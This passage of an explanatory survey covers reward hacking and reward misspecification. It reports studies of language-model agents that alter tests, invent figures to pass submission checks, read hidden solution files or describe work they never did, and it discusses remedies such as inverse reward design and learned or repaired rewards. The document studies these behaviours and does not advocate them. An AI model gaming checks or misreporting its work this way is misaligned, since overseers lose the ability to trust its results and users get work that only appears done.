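*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied more cases and gave the agents more guidance. Scientists proposed 15 follow-up studies to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and stated in advance what a successful paper would have to establish. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every proposed study. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

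The agents knew the conditions, so these failures are mainly in execution. An agent does not need a measure of success to know that it should not report an experiment it never ran. Such a report can result from carelessness or deliberate gaming, and the count does not distinguish the two. The task still required judgement, since about half of the studies were exploratory and the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question.

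GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, so its lead deserves some caution.

### Paid work

Agents that could work only towards a supplied score should do badly at jobs where a client describes what she wants and then judges the result. The Remote Labor Index tests this by giving agents real freelance projects and counting how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 per cent.

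A rise of this size makes it hard to argue that agents cannot produce good work without a numerical target. It is less informative about whether they choose good measures of success. Many commissions, such as floor plans and short animations, have familiar standards that a model could have learned from examples, and an agent may meet those standards without working out what the particular client needs. The index also records only the final verdict, so a floor plan rejected because the agent misunderstood what the client wanted counts the same as one rejected because the agent drew a wall in the wrong place.

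## Knowing the intended task without pursuing it

An agent may also fail to do the intended task when it understands the task perfectly well, because something else earns more reward. Suppose the designers of the corridor robot connect it to a language model that can answer questions about the delivery. The robot can name the recipient and correctly predict that she will complain if it leaves the parcel on an empty doormat. But the designers trained it with the original reward, which counts parcels on the mat. When the recipient is waiting in cell 3, the robot goes past her and puts the parcel on the mat in cell 5.

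Here, an agent knows the intended task if it can reliably tell which outcomes its users would accept and which they would not. It pursues the task if this knowledge affects its behaviour, so that it would act differently if the users wanted something else but the reward stayed the same. The agents that played CoinRun and Pong gave no sign of knowing what people wanted. A language model can often state what its user wants, so ignorance is no longer the obvious explanation when it games a task.

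### Whether a capable agent would do what people meant

Some people doubt that a very capable agent could know what people meant and do something else. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) discusses a well-known thought experiment in which programmers tell a superintelligent AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He considers this incoherent because the AI is supposed to be too clever for anyone to stop, yet it believes that benevolence might mean forcing people into something against their will.

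Such an AI would also know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it often has to cut a search short. So when its programmers protest that they did not intend the drip, it should suspect its own reasoning. It could carry on only by treating its conclusions as infallible, which contradicts what it knows about itself. Loosemore expects it to notice the contradiction and modify itself to be safe.

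Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2013 with what became known as "the genie knows but doesn't care". The genie understands its programmers' intentions, but it acts on the objective they wrote when they understood less. Barnett (2023) points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this genie obeys in the sense that it maximises exactly the objective it received, but it does not care what the programmers meant by it. Barnett also quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked, comparing this to how people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent.

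The disagreement is about what counts as an error. The programmers' protest is good evidence that the plan is not what they wanted, but the plan is a mistake by the agent's standards only if the agent's objective is to do what they wanted. Loosemore more persuasively suggests that a capable AI would probably resemble a human mind, in which many weak constraints act together and no single badly written goal can dominate. However, that helps only if respect for people's intentions is one of the constraints.

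Adding a term for people's objections does not obviously solve the problem. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a machine that brings about whatever future its user specifies. The machine gives a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses its regret button. A burning beam then falls on the user before they can reach the button, so the penalty never applies.

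Language models have changed this debate. Barnett argued that GPT-4 generally did what users intended, not just what they literally said, and could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He thought this made human values easier to specify than MIRI's researchers had suggested. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values, and he agreed that MIRI had never predicted that AI would fail to understand them. Both sides therefore accept that knowing human values is different from pursuing them, but they disagree about how hard each is to achieve.

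Reinforcement learning gives Bensinger's reply a concrete mechanism. The training algorithm calculates a score and adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, rather than giving the agent the reward as an instruction to interpret. If an agent notices that the score doesn't capture the intended task and does that task anyway, it may score lower, and training then makes that behaviour less likely.

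### How a checkable reward reinforces gaming

Developers now train many language models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program checks the result, but usually not how the model got it.

In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

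$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard programming problem. Seven are honest attempts that fail, and one passes by altering the test. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the answer that alters the test gets $A = 2.65$ and each honest attempt gets $-0.38$. Training therefore reinforces altering the test and discourages honest attempts, whatever the model knows about the test's purpose.

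On an easier problem, where four honest answers also pass and three fail, all five passing answers get 0.77, so gaming earns no more than solving the problem. If every answer fails, all the rewards are equal and the algorithm learns nothing from them.

The algorithm can't reinforce gaming of the tests if the model never does it, but a very low initial rate can be enough. If a model gives eight answers to each of 4,000 problems and games one answer in a thousand, it does so about 32 times in a single pass through the training set.

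### An arithmetic game with two checks

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small task that let them measure this exactly. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, for example, the answer is 3 × 7 + 5. The researchers presented each problem as a programming task. The model received one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and a second file with a test. It could edit both files.

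The visible check gives a reward of 1 if the test passes after the model's edits. The hidden check compares the model's answer with the original numbers and target, and the researchers never used it as a reward. A model that passes the visible check and fails the hidden one has gamed the task. It might change the target to 15, which is 3 + 5 + 7, or change the test to accept anything.

The researchers first trained eight small open models directly with reinforcement learning. Two learned to game the test, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. An exploitable reward was therefore not enough to make most of these models exploit it.

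They then added an earlier training stage, in which models that had not learned to game the test imitated solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Developers often prepare models this way, and often keep only the solutions that pass the available check. Of the 15,599 solutions that passed, fewer than 200 (about 1.2 per cent) had gamed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to game the test, but it sometimes did when it could not find an answer.

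After this stage, the models still almost never gamed the test. Reinforcement learning then made some of them game it much more often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, gamed 96.3 per cent of problems when it always chose its most probable output. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent. When the researchers removed the gamed solutions and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it hardly ever gamed the test, which is strong evidence that those few examples were the cause.

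A model that resisted gaming when 1.2 per cent of its examples were gamed could still give in at a higher share. In a separate experiment with 2,000 examples, Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two smaller models, reached a gaming rate of about 80 per cent whether 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the examples were gamed, though it got there sooner with the higher shares.

The examples also seem to have influenced how models gamed the task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always changed the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from reinforcement alone, always changed the problem.

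Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the behaviour transferred by giving three of the trained models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Another language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had gamed them, for instance by copying in the expected answers. The rate of gaming rose from 4 to 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B reached 17 per cent. Rates were lower on a harder set of programming problems.

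Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards, because copying answers is a different technique from rewriting a test. This is plausible, but the rate is the share of gamed solutions among those that pass the visible tests, so it also rises if a model solves fewer problems honestly. If 4 gamed and 96 honest solutions pass, the rate is 4 per cent. If 4 gamed and only 6 honest solutions pass after training, it is 40 per cent, although the model games no more often than before.

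The experiment also leaves open what the models knew. Some abandoned correct solutions as they learned to game the test, so inability does not explain their behaviour. But a model that makes the same edit on nearly every problem may be acting out of habit, without considering what anyone wanted. Khalifa and colleagues say that reward hacking requires a loophole but no hidden agenda.

### How often language models game their tasks

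Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured gaming in 13 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek released in 2024 and 2025. The tasks were realistic multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or finding the cause of a fault in a service's logs. The agent could solve each task honestly or take a shortcut, such as inventing an intermediate result. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring.

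The rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. This fits the mechanism described above, although the two models' later training differed in other ways.

Capability does not explain the differences in gaming rates. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks and OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9 per cent, but o3's gaming rate was 11.8 per cent and Opus 4.5's was zero. This counts against both the idea that enough capability makes an agent do what people meant and the idea that capability inevitably leads to gaming.

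Thaman made harder versions of the tasks that took more work to complete honestly but offered the same shortcuts. The gaming rate rose for all 13 models, even where it had been zero. It reached 1.2 per cent for Opus 4.5, 1.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero, though the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be individually significant. When tasks formed a chain, gaming increased sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check.

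Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested whether a model that games one kind of task also games others. They gave 12 models from 2025 and early 2026 a set of 21 text games, called Hack-Verifiable TextArena, and a set of files. Depending on the game, the files contained the solution, code with an exploitable bug, or an opponent's private instructions, which the agent could read or add to. Software recorded whether the agent took advantage of the files in any of three consecutive games.

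The average rate was 17.2 per cent, but a model's rate for one opportunity was a poor predictor of its rate for another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the hidden solution in 1.8 per cent of runs and the bug in 36 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bug in 8 per cent, the lowest rate of any model, but tampered with its opponent's instructions in 31.4 per cent, by far the highest.

Rates of cheating are much higher when no honest solution can pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification, which a model had to violate to pass. On realistic software repairs, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of tasks when one expected result was wrong and 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong expected result,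 it passed only 2.9 per cent.

Roth and colleagues write that the evaluation organisation METR reported in June 2025 that o3 gamed 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Researchers have tested o3 in many settings, so its results show how much a single model's rate of gaming can vary.

| Setting | Rate of gaming by o3 |
|---|---|
| Multi-step jobs, standard versions | 11.8% |
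| Multi-step jobs, hard versions | 19.6% |
| Text games, solution in a file | 29.1% |
| Text games, exploitable bug | 35% |
| Text games, opponent's instructions in a file | 0% |
| AI research tasks | 30% |
| Software repairs, contradictory tests | 49% |
| The same repairs, with an option to report the fault | 12% |

It would therefore be misleading to give a single rate at which o3 games its tasks. The researchers also counted different behaviours as gaming. In the text games, the model only had to open the file containing the solution, while in the software repairs it had to pass a test that no correct program could pass. All the models in these studies predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

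Even the effect of difficulty depends on the setting. Harder versions led to more gaming in the multi-step jobs and most of the text games, but on the impossible repairs, models gamed more often when the original task was easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model working on a difficult repair may spend so long understanding the program that it has less time to find a way to pass the test.

### Whether models recognise the mismatch

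The altered tests provide some evidence about what models know. GPT-5 gamed 92 per cent of the programming puzzles with added contradictory tests when the instruction was loosely worded. When Zhong and colleagues told it to look for flawed tests, and to stop and explain the problem if it found one, the rate fell to 1 per cent. The same change reduced o3's rate from more than 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The models could evidently detect the contradiction in many of these cases, but they may have noticed it only because the stricter instruction told them to look for it.

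An experiment on the software repairs is more informative, because the models had strict instructions throughout. Normally, a model whose code failed the tests saw the results and had to keep trying. When the researchers let models report the fault and end the task, GPT-5's rate of gaming the tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent, though the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Without that option, the models had no way to finish honestly, just as the corridor robot had no action for asking a question. GPT-5 probably recognised many of the faulty tests and gamed them partly because it had to submit something.

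Individual cases can be hard to interpret. In one repair, Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated names for some settings, but the altered test required it to prefer an old name. It preferred the old name and said the program should remain compatible with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was a pretext or an honest misunderstanding. Compatibility is a normal concern in software, and a programmer might make the same mistake in good faith.

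Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can show what they were considering. Among the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72 per cent of gaming cases included an explicit rationale. In these rationales, the models usually presented the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving. One agent found a folder that seemed to contain precomputed results and reasoned that checking it would be more efficient than searching the raw logs. It may have thought this was allowed, since nobody had told it otherwise.

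Another agent had to train and evaluate a statistical model. It saw that the submission check only tested whether certain figures were present, so it made up plausible ones, reasoning that time was short and it needed a valid submission. This is much harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because anyone who understands what an evaluation is knows that it can't consist of invented figures.

Roth and colleagues argue that the gaming in their experiments was often deliberate. In some of the reasoning they read, models dismissed legitimate ways of playing a game and acknowledged its rules before breaking them. Over ten consecutive games of Wordle, in which a player guesses a hidden word, a model that had used the hidden solution once almost always used it again.

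The models opened the file repeatedly, so they were not doing it by accident. But an agent that thought it was allowed to read the file would also keep reading it. The models' acknowledgement of the rules is better evidence, although it comes from selected examples. Written reasoning can also omit what influenced a decision, and 28 per cent of the cases Thaman examined had no explicit rationale.

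An evaluator can also ask a model afterwards whether it did what the user wanted, but the answer may not show what guided the model at the time. The question suggests that something was wrong, and the model may judge its work as it would judge someone else's, by comparing the record with the instructions. A person who rereads a brief may likewise realise that they misunderstood it the first time.

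Given this objection, the answer does not establish that the model knowingly ignored its user. But a model must have the relevant concepts to identify the mismatch correctly without being told about it, so the task was probably not beyond its understanding. It is still uncertain whether the model used this understanding when it acted.

### Telling ignorance from indifference

Evaluators could learn more by arranging the evidence before the agent acts. The table compares an agent that does not know what its users want with one that knows but ignores it.

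| Test | An agent that does not know | An agent that knows but is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| In a separate conversation, ask whether the shortcut would satisfy the user | Approves of it or is unsure | Recognises that it would not |
| Tell the agent what the user wants, without forbidding anything or changing the reward | Stops taking the shortcut | Continues |
| Change what the user wants, tell the agent, and leave the reward unchanged | Adjusts its behaviour | Can describe the new aim but behaves as before |

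The first test establishes only what the agent knows, while the other two show whether that knowledge affects its behaviour. In the corridor, the designers could tell the robot that the recipient is in cell 3 and wants the parcel there. If the robot had thought the doormat was the point of the task, it should now go to cell 3. If it repeats the information correctly and still goes to cell 5, ignorance of her wishes cannot be the reason. The designers would also have to check that it can put a parcel down in cell 3, since an agent with a fixed habit might be unable to act on what it knows.

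Existing experiments mostly use prohibitions, which combine information with an instruction. Roth and colleagues compared prompts that gave only the rules of a game, prompts that told the model to follow them, and prompts that explicitly forbade hacking and unintended behaviour. Gaming decreased at each step but did not disappear. Some models may not have realised the files were off limits, or they may have known but given an explicit ban more weight than an unstated wish. An evaluator could separate these explanations by telling the model only that someone had left the solution in the folder by mistake.

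The gaming that remained under an explicit ban is harder to attribute to ignorance, but some of it may be innocent. Roth and colleagues note that an agent might open a file out of curiosity, or a weak player might trigger a bug without realising it.

Indifference is also a matter of degree. GPT-5's fall from 92 to 1 per cent shows that it was not indifferent to what people wanted once they had spelled it out. It may instead have given too little weight to wishes that were implicit or that conflicted with passing the tests. Such an agent could behave well whenever its users anticipate the shortcut and forbid it, but still game the tasks where they do not.

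## Inferring the intended task from the stated reward

An agent that takes every shortcut nobody has forbidden treats its reward as the definition of success. Designers could instead build an agent that treats the reward as evidence of what they wanted. If they wrote "+1 for a parcel on the doormat in cell 5", they evidently cared about deliveries and probably pictured a corridor with the recipient standing by the mat.

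### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) made this idea precise. Designers usually write a reward with particular training situations in mind and make sure it works there. An agent should therefore trust the reward in those situations and be less sure of it elsewhere.

The agent starts with a model of the designer. Suppose the true reward is $r$ and the designer writes a proxy $\tilde r$. Let $J_r(\tilde r)$ be the true return, in the training environment, of an agent that optimises this proxy. The model assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work well in training:

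$$P(\tilde r \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta J_r(\tilde r)}}{Z(r)}, \qquad Z(r) = \sum_{r'} e^{\beta J_r(r')}$$

The sum covers every proxy $r'$ the designer could have written, and $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. When $\beta$ is 0, the designer picks a proxy at random, and when it is high, the designer almost always picks the best one.

The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the proxy to the true reward:

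$$P(r \mid \tilde r) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r)\,P(r)$$

If two candidate rewards give the same return for everything the agent might do in training, the designer's choice of stated reward is no evidence for one over the other, so their relative probabilities do not change.

Finally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the agent plan by sampling some candidate rewards and choosing the route that does best under the least favourable of them. Maximising the average over the candidates would discard the information about uncertainty, because it gives the same plan as a single averaged reward. Comparing the candidates requires a common reference point, since adding a constant to one candidate's rewards can change which candidate looks worst without changing which route is best under it. Measuring every reward relative to typical behaviour in training worked best.

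### The lava experiment

They tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps also included 5 per cent lava, which the designer had forgotten to penalise.

In the simplest version, the robot could detect lava, but the training map contained none. Any reward or penalty for lava would therefore have produced the same behaviour in training. Some of the candidate rewards penalised lava heavily, so the cautious robot went round it, while a robot that took the proxy literally drove through it. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but only one of them identified lava as the target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

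A harder version gave the robot no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The method still worked about as well when the designer had fitted the proxy directly to these measurements. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to account for behaviour planned on the labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the measurements.

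Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar *good* things, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims for similar caution during training by weakening updates where the proxy probably differs from the true reward.

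### Two explanations of the doormat

Suppose the corridor robot assigns a prior probability of one half to each of two explanations of its original reward, "cell 5 matters" and "the recipient matters". To keep the calculation simple, the episode ends as soon as the robot puts the parcel down.

The recipient was in cell 5 throughout training. Delivering to the doormat therefore had a true return of $0.9^4$, or 0.656, under both explanations. Any other behaviour that the designers could have encouraged would also have had equal returns under both, so $Z$ is the same too. The two likelihoods are equal and cancel out:

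$$P(\text{recipient matters} \mid \text{doormat reward}) = \frac{0.5\,L}{0.5\,L + 0.5\,L} = 0.5$$

Here $L$ is the shared likelihood. However skilled the designers are, the robot learns nothing about which explanation is right.

After training, the recipient moves to cell 2. The robot is in cell 1 with the parcel. Suppose the designers have now given the robot an "ask" action, which takes one step and always gets a true answer. The table gives the discounted return of each plan.

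| Plan | If cell 5 matters | If the recipient matters | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to cell 5 | 0.656 | 0 | 0.328 | 0 |
| Deliver to cell 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Keep the parcel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then deliver | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Asking is the best plan both on average and in the worst case. A robot that could not ask and maximised the average would go to cell 2, but only because cell 2 is closer. Of the remaining plans, keeping the parcel has the best worst case if a wrong delivery does any harm.

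Varied training would have made the designers' choice more informative. Suppose the recipient had been in cell 2 for half of the training episodes, and the designers had chosen the doormat reward over a reward for reaching the recipient. If she was what mattered, their choice would have reduced the average return from 0.778 to 0.328. Skilled designers would be unlikely to make that choice, so with $\beta = 10$, the probability that cell 5 matters rises to 0.99.

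But the designers may have forgotten to update the reward. The robot would then be almost certain of the wrong explanation because it had overestimated them. With $\beta = 1$ the probability rises only to 0.60, so the result depends heavily on the value someone chooses for $\beta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model of designers' errors leaves out systematic mistakes.

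The true goal may also be missing from the list of candidates. If the designers would be happy for the neighbour in cell 3 to take the parcel, but neither explanation includes this, no evidence about the two will lead the robot to her door. The method can't be expected to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. In the lava world, for example, a robot that could only add up weighted colour values might have no candidate that penalised lava correctly. Somebody still has to choose the candidates, just as somebody had to choose the single reward.

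### Agents that steer what they learn

An agent that asks questions while it works may be able to influence the answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever answer comes first. In the paper's small grid world, a banker gets 10 for reaching the money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and every move subtracts 0.1. An agent that has not asked anyone counts each reward at half its value.

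Suppose both parents would say "doctor", and the agent can predict this. If it asks, the money becomes worthless to it, so it learns not to ask and goes straight for the money. This returns 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 under the doctor's reward, compared with 0.9 for going straight for the stethoscope.

If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walks to the mother to get the answer "banker" and then comes back for the money. Under the banker's reward, this returns 9.5, whereas going directly to the money would have returned 9.9. The detour is also wasteful under the doctor's reward.

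Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward it ends up with. They prefer an uninfluenceable process, in which the reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control. For example, an agent could be told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, which it cannot change. If it is told to maximise the reward that *will* be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. They fix this by referring instead to the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on.

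Inverse reward design in its basic form resembles the hour-old envelope, since the designers have already written the proxy. The problem can return if the robot asks follow-up questions. Suppose the designers would answer "cell 5" and the recipient would answer "bring it to me". A robot that adopts the first answer it hears would rather ask the recipient, because cell 2 is closer. A robot that treats each answer as evidence about what the designers already wanted would instead ask whoever knew best what they wanted.

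The second robot is harder to build than to describe. Armstrong and colleagues think that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must settle a lot in advance, including what counts as asking.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Designers who cannot write a good reward may still recognise good behaviour when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward $\hat r$ from the answers, assuming that people prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

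$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. A difference of 1 in favour of the first clip means that people should choose it 73 per cent of the time. The agent trained on the predicted reward while people continued to compare new clips of its behaviour. About 700 comparisons came close to matching the true reward in simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 human comparisons the agent still could not finish the first level of one of them, Qbert. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a reward for a backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant one.

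However, the learned reward is also a proxy. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Continuing to collect comparisons helps, but only if the judges can see what matters. People wrongly thought the robot hand was grasping an object because they could not judge depth, and OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture.

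Learned rewards can also rely on shortcuts. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes reward models for language models that rely on features that merely correlate with quality, causing faults such as a bias towards long answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that wrongly giving a bad answer even a middling score can delay learning if that score is above the model's current average.

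### Repairing a reward with feedback

Learning a reward from nothing discards whatever the designers got right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the designers' reward and learn only a correction $g$, which depends on the state, the action and the next state:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects comparisons between its behaviour and a reference policy's. It then fits the correction to all the comparisons so far. The method is designed to leave rewards unchanged for pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. When the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one, since most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that assigns too much reward.

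In the corridor with the original reward, people would prefer a robot that delivers the parcel once over one that loops forever. The correction could then be to add a penalty for picking the parcel up off the mat, leaving the rest of the reward unchanged.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove guarantees for two versions of their method. The first version deliberately explores uncertain policies, and its guarantee applies to small environments where the true return is a weighted sum of known features. The total return lost over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The second version is simpler, and they used it in their main experiments. Once its policy stops changing between rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee requires error-free comparisons based on how far each attempt falls short of the best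 possible behaviour, a condition that the simulated comparisons in the experiments did not meet. The simpler version may also stop at a policy that is not the best, because a comparison leads to no correction when the current policy beats the reference and the proxy also ranks it higher.

The experiments covered traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and tomato watering, with proxies like those Laidlaw's team used. Policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in all four. In every environment except traffic, the method was significantly better than all the alternatives in at least one round, and after the first round of comparisons no alternative was significantly better than it in any environment. One alternative, which learned a reward from scratch, still had the wrong reward for the tomato task after 1,800 comparisons. It rewarded the agent for being on a tomato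 square rather than for watering each tomato once, so the agent stayed at a single tomato.

Repairing a proxy reward works only if the proxy is useful to begin with. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the proxy in the tomato task with a random network, the method did not get close to the best policy. The repaired reward is also still a proxy, and in the diabetes simulation, training on it for much longer than during the repair eventually made the treatment worse.

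The method needs fewer comparisons than its rivals, but still needs many. Each round used 361 in the two smallest cases and 6,241 in the pandemic simulation. A program made all of these comparisons using the true reward. At half a minute per comparison, a person would need 52 hours for one round of the pandemic task. People would also make different mistakes from the program's, which were random.

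### Language models as reward writers

A description in words can give the robot evidence about the intended task that was missing from its training in the corridor. If the robot reads "bring each parcel to the person named on the label", it might raise its prior for "the recipient matters" to 0.95. The doormat reward still provides no evidence either way, so the probability stays at 0.95. Going straight to cell 2 now has an average return of 0.855, compared with 0.80 for asking first, so the robot can reasonably deliver without asking.

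Several systems use a language model to turn such descriptions into rewards. *MLREF* (2026), for example, prompts the model for a reward function that "will help the agent learn the task described in text". Eureka, an influential earlier system, had GPT-4 write hundreds of candidate rewards, trained agents on them and repeatedly improved the best. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such methods often require either human feedback or an extensive search. They also don't specifically guard against loopholes in the rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that the rewards its method generates are not generally potential-based, so they can change which policy is best.

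Eureka revises its rewards using only numbers, such as the total for each part of the reward. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds video to this feedback. GPT-5 divides an instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards as program code. The system trains a policy on each candidate, and GPT-5 watches video of the results, scores each subtask and explains what went wrong. It then rewrites the best reward, and the process runs for five rounds in all.

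They compared this system with Eureka, also running on GPT-5, and with human-written rewards for the same benchmarks. Success means reaching the final goal, while alignment measures how well the behaviour follows the whole instruction. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Reward written by | Tabletop tasks: alignment | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: alignment | Humanoid tasks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
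| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

One task required a humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package. The new system's early rewards also got the package to the target every time, but the robot leaned on it with its torso, and alignment was only 0.30. GPT-5 detected this in the video and changed the code so that the robot earned reward for moving the package only while both hands were touching it. Alignment eventually rose to 0.68. In a separate test on this task and one tabletop task, adding video analysis raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, so the video analysis apparently helped more than another attempt at the code.

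The alignment score is a proxy, because another language model, GPT-4.1, produced it by rating five videos of each policy. If GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 overlook the same faults, a reward could pass both the search and the final test even though people would reject the behaviour it produces. Lee and colleagues also report that GPT-5's visual reasoning is imperfect and that rewards for different subtasks can conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it at the basket, much as the grasping reward kept one of Popov's agents from stacking its brick.

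Even a perfect reward writer would not give the trained agent an understanding of the task. GPT-5 read the instruction and inferred that the robot should use both hands, but the humanoid's policy received only the resulting reward. If someone changed the instruction from "push" to "pull", GPT-5 could write a new reward at once, but the policy would keep pushing until someone retrained it. In an agent built for inverse reward design, by contrast, the planner uses the inferred goal to choose actions. A language model that both infers the goal and acts is not guaranteed to act on the goal it infers, and training on a flawed reward can still teach it to pursue something else.
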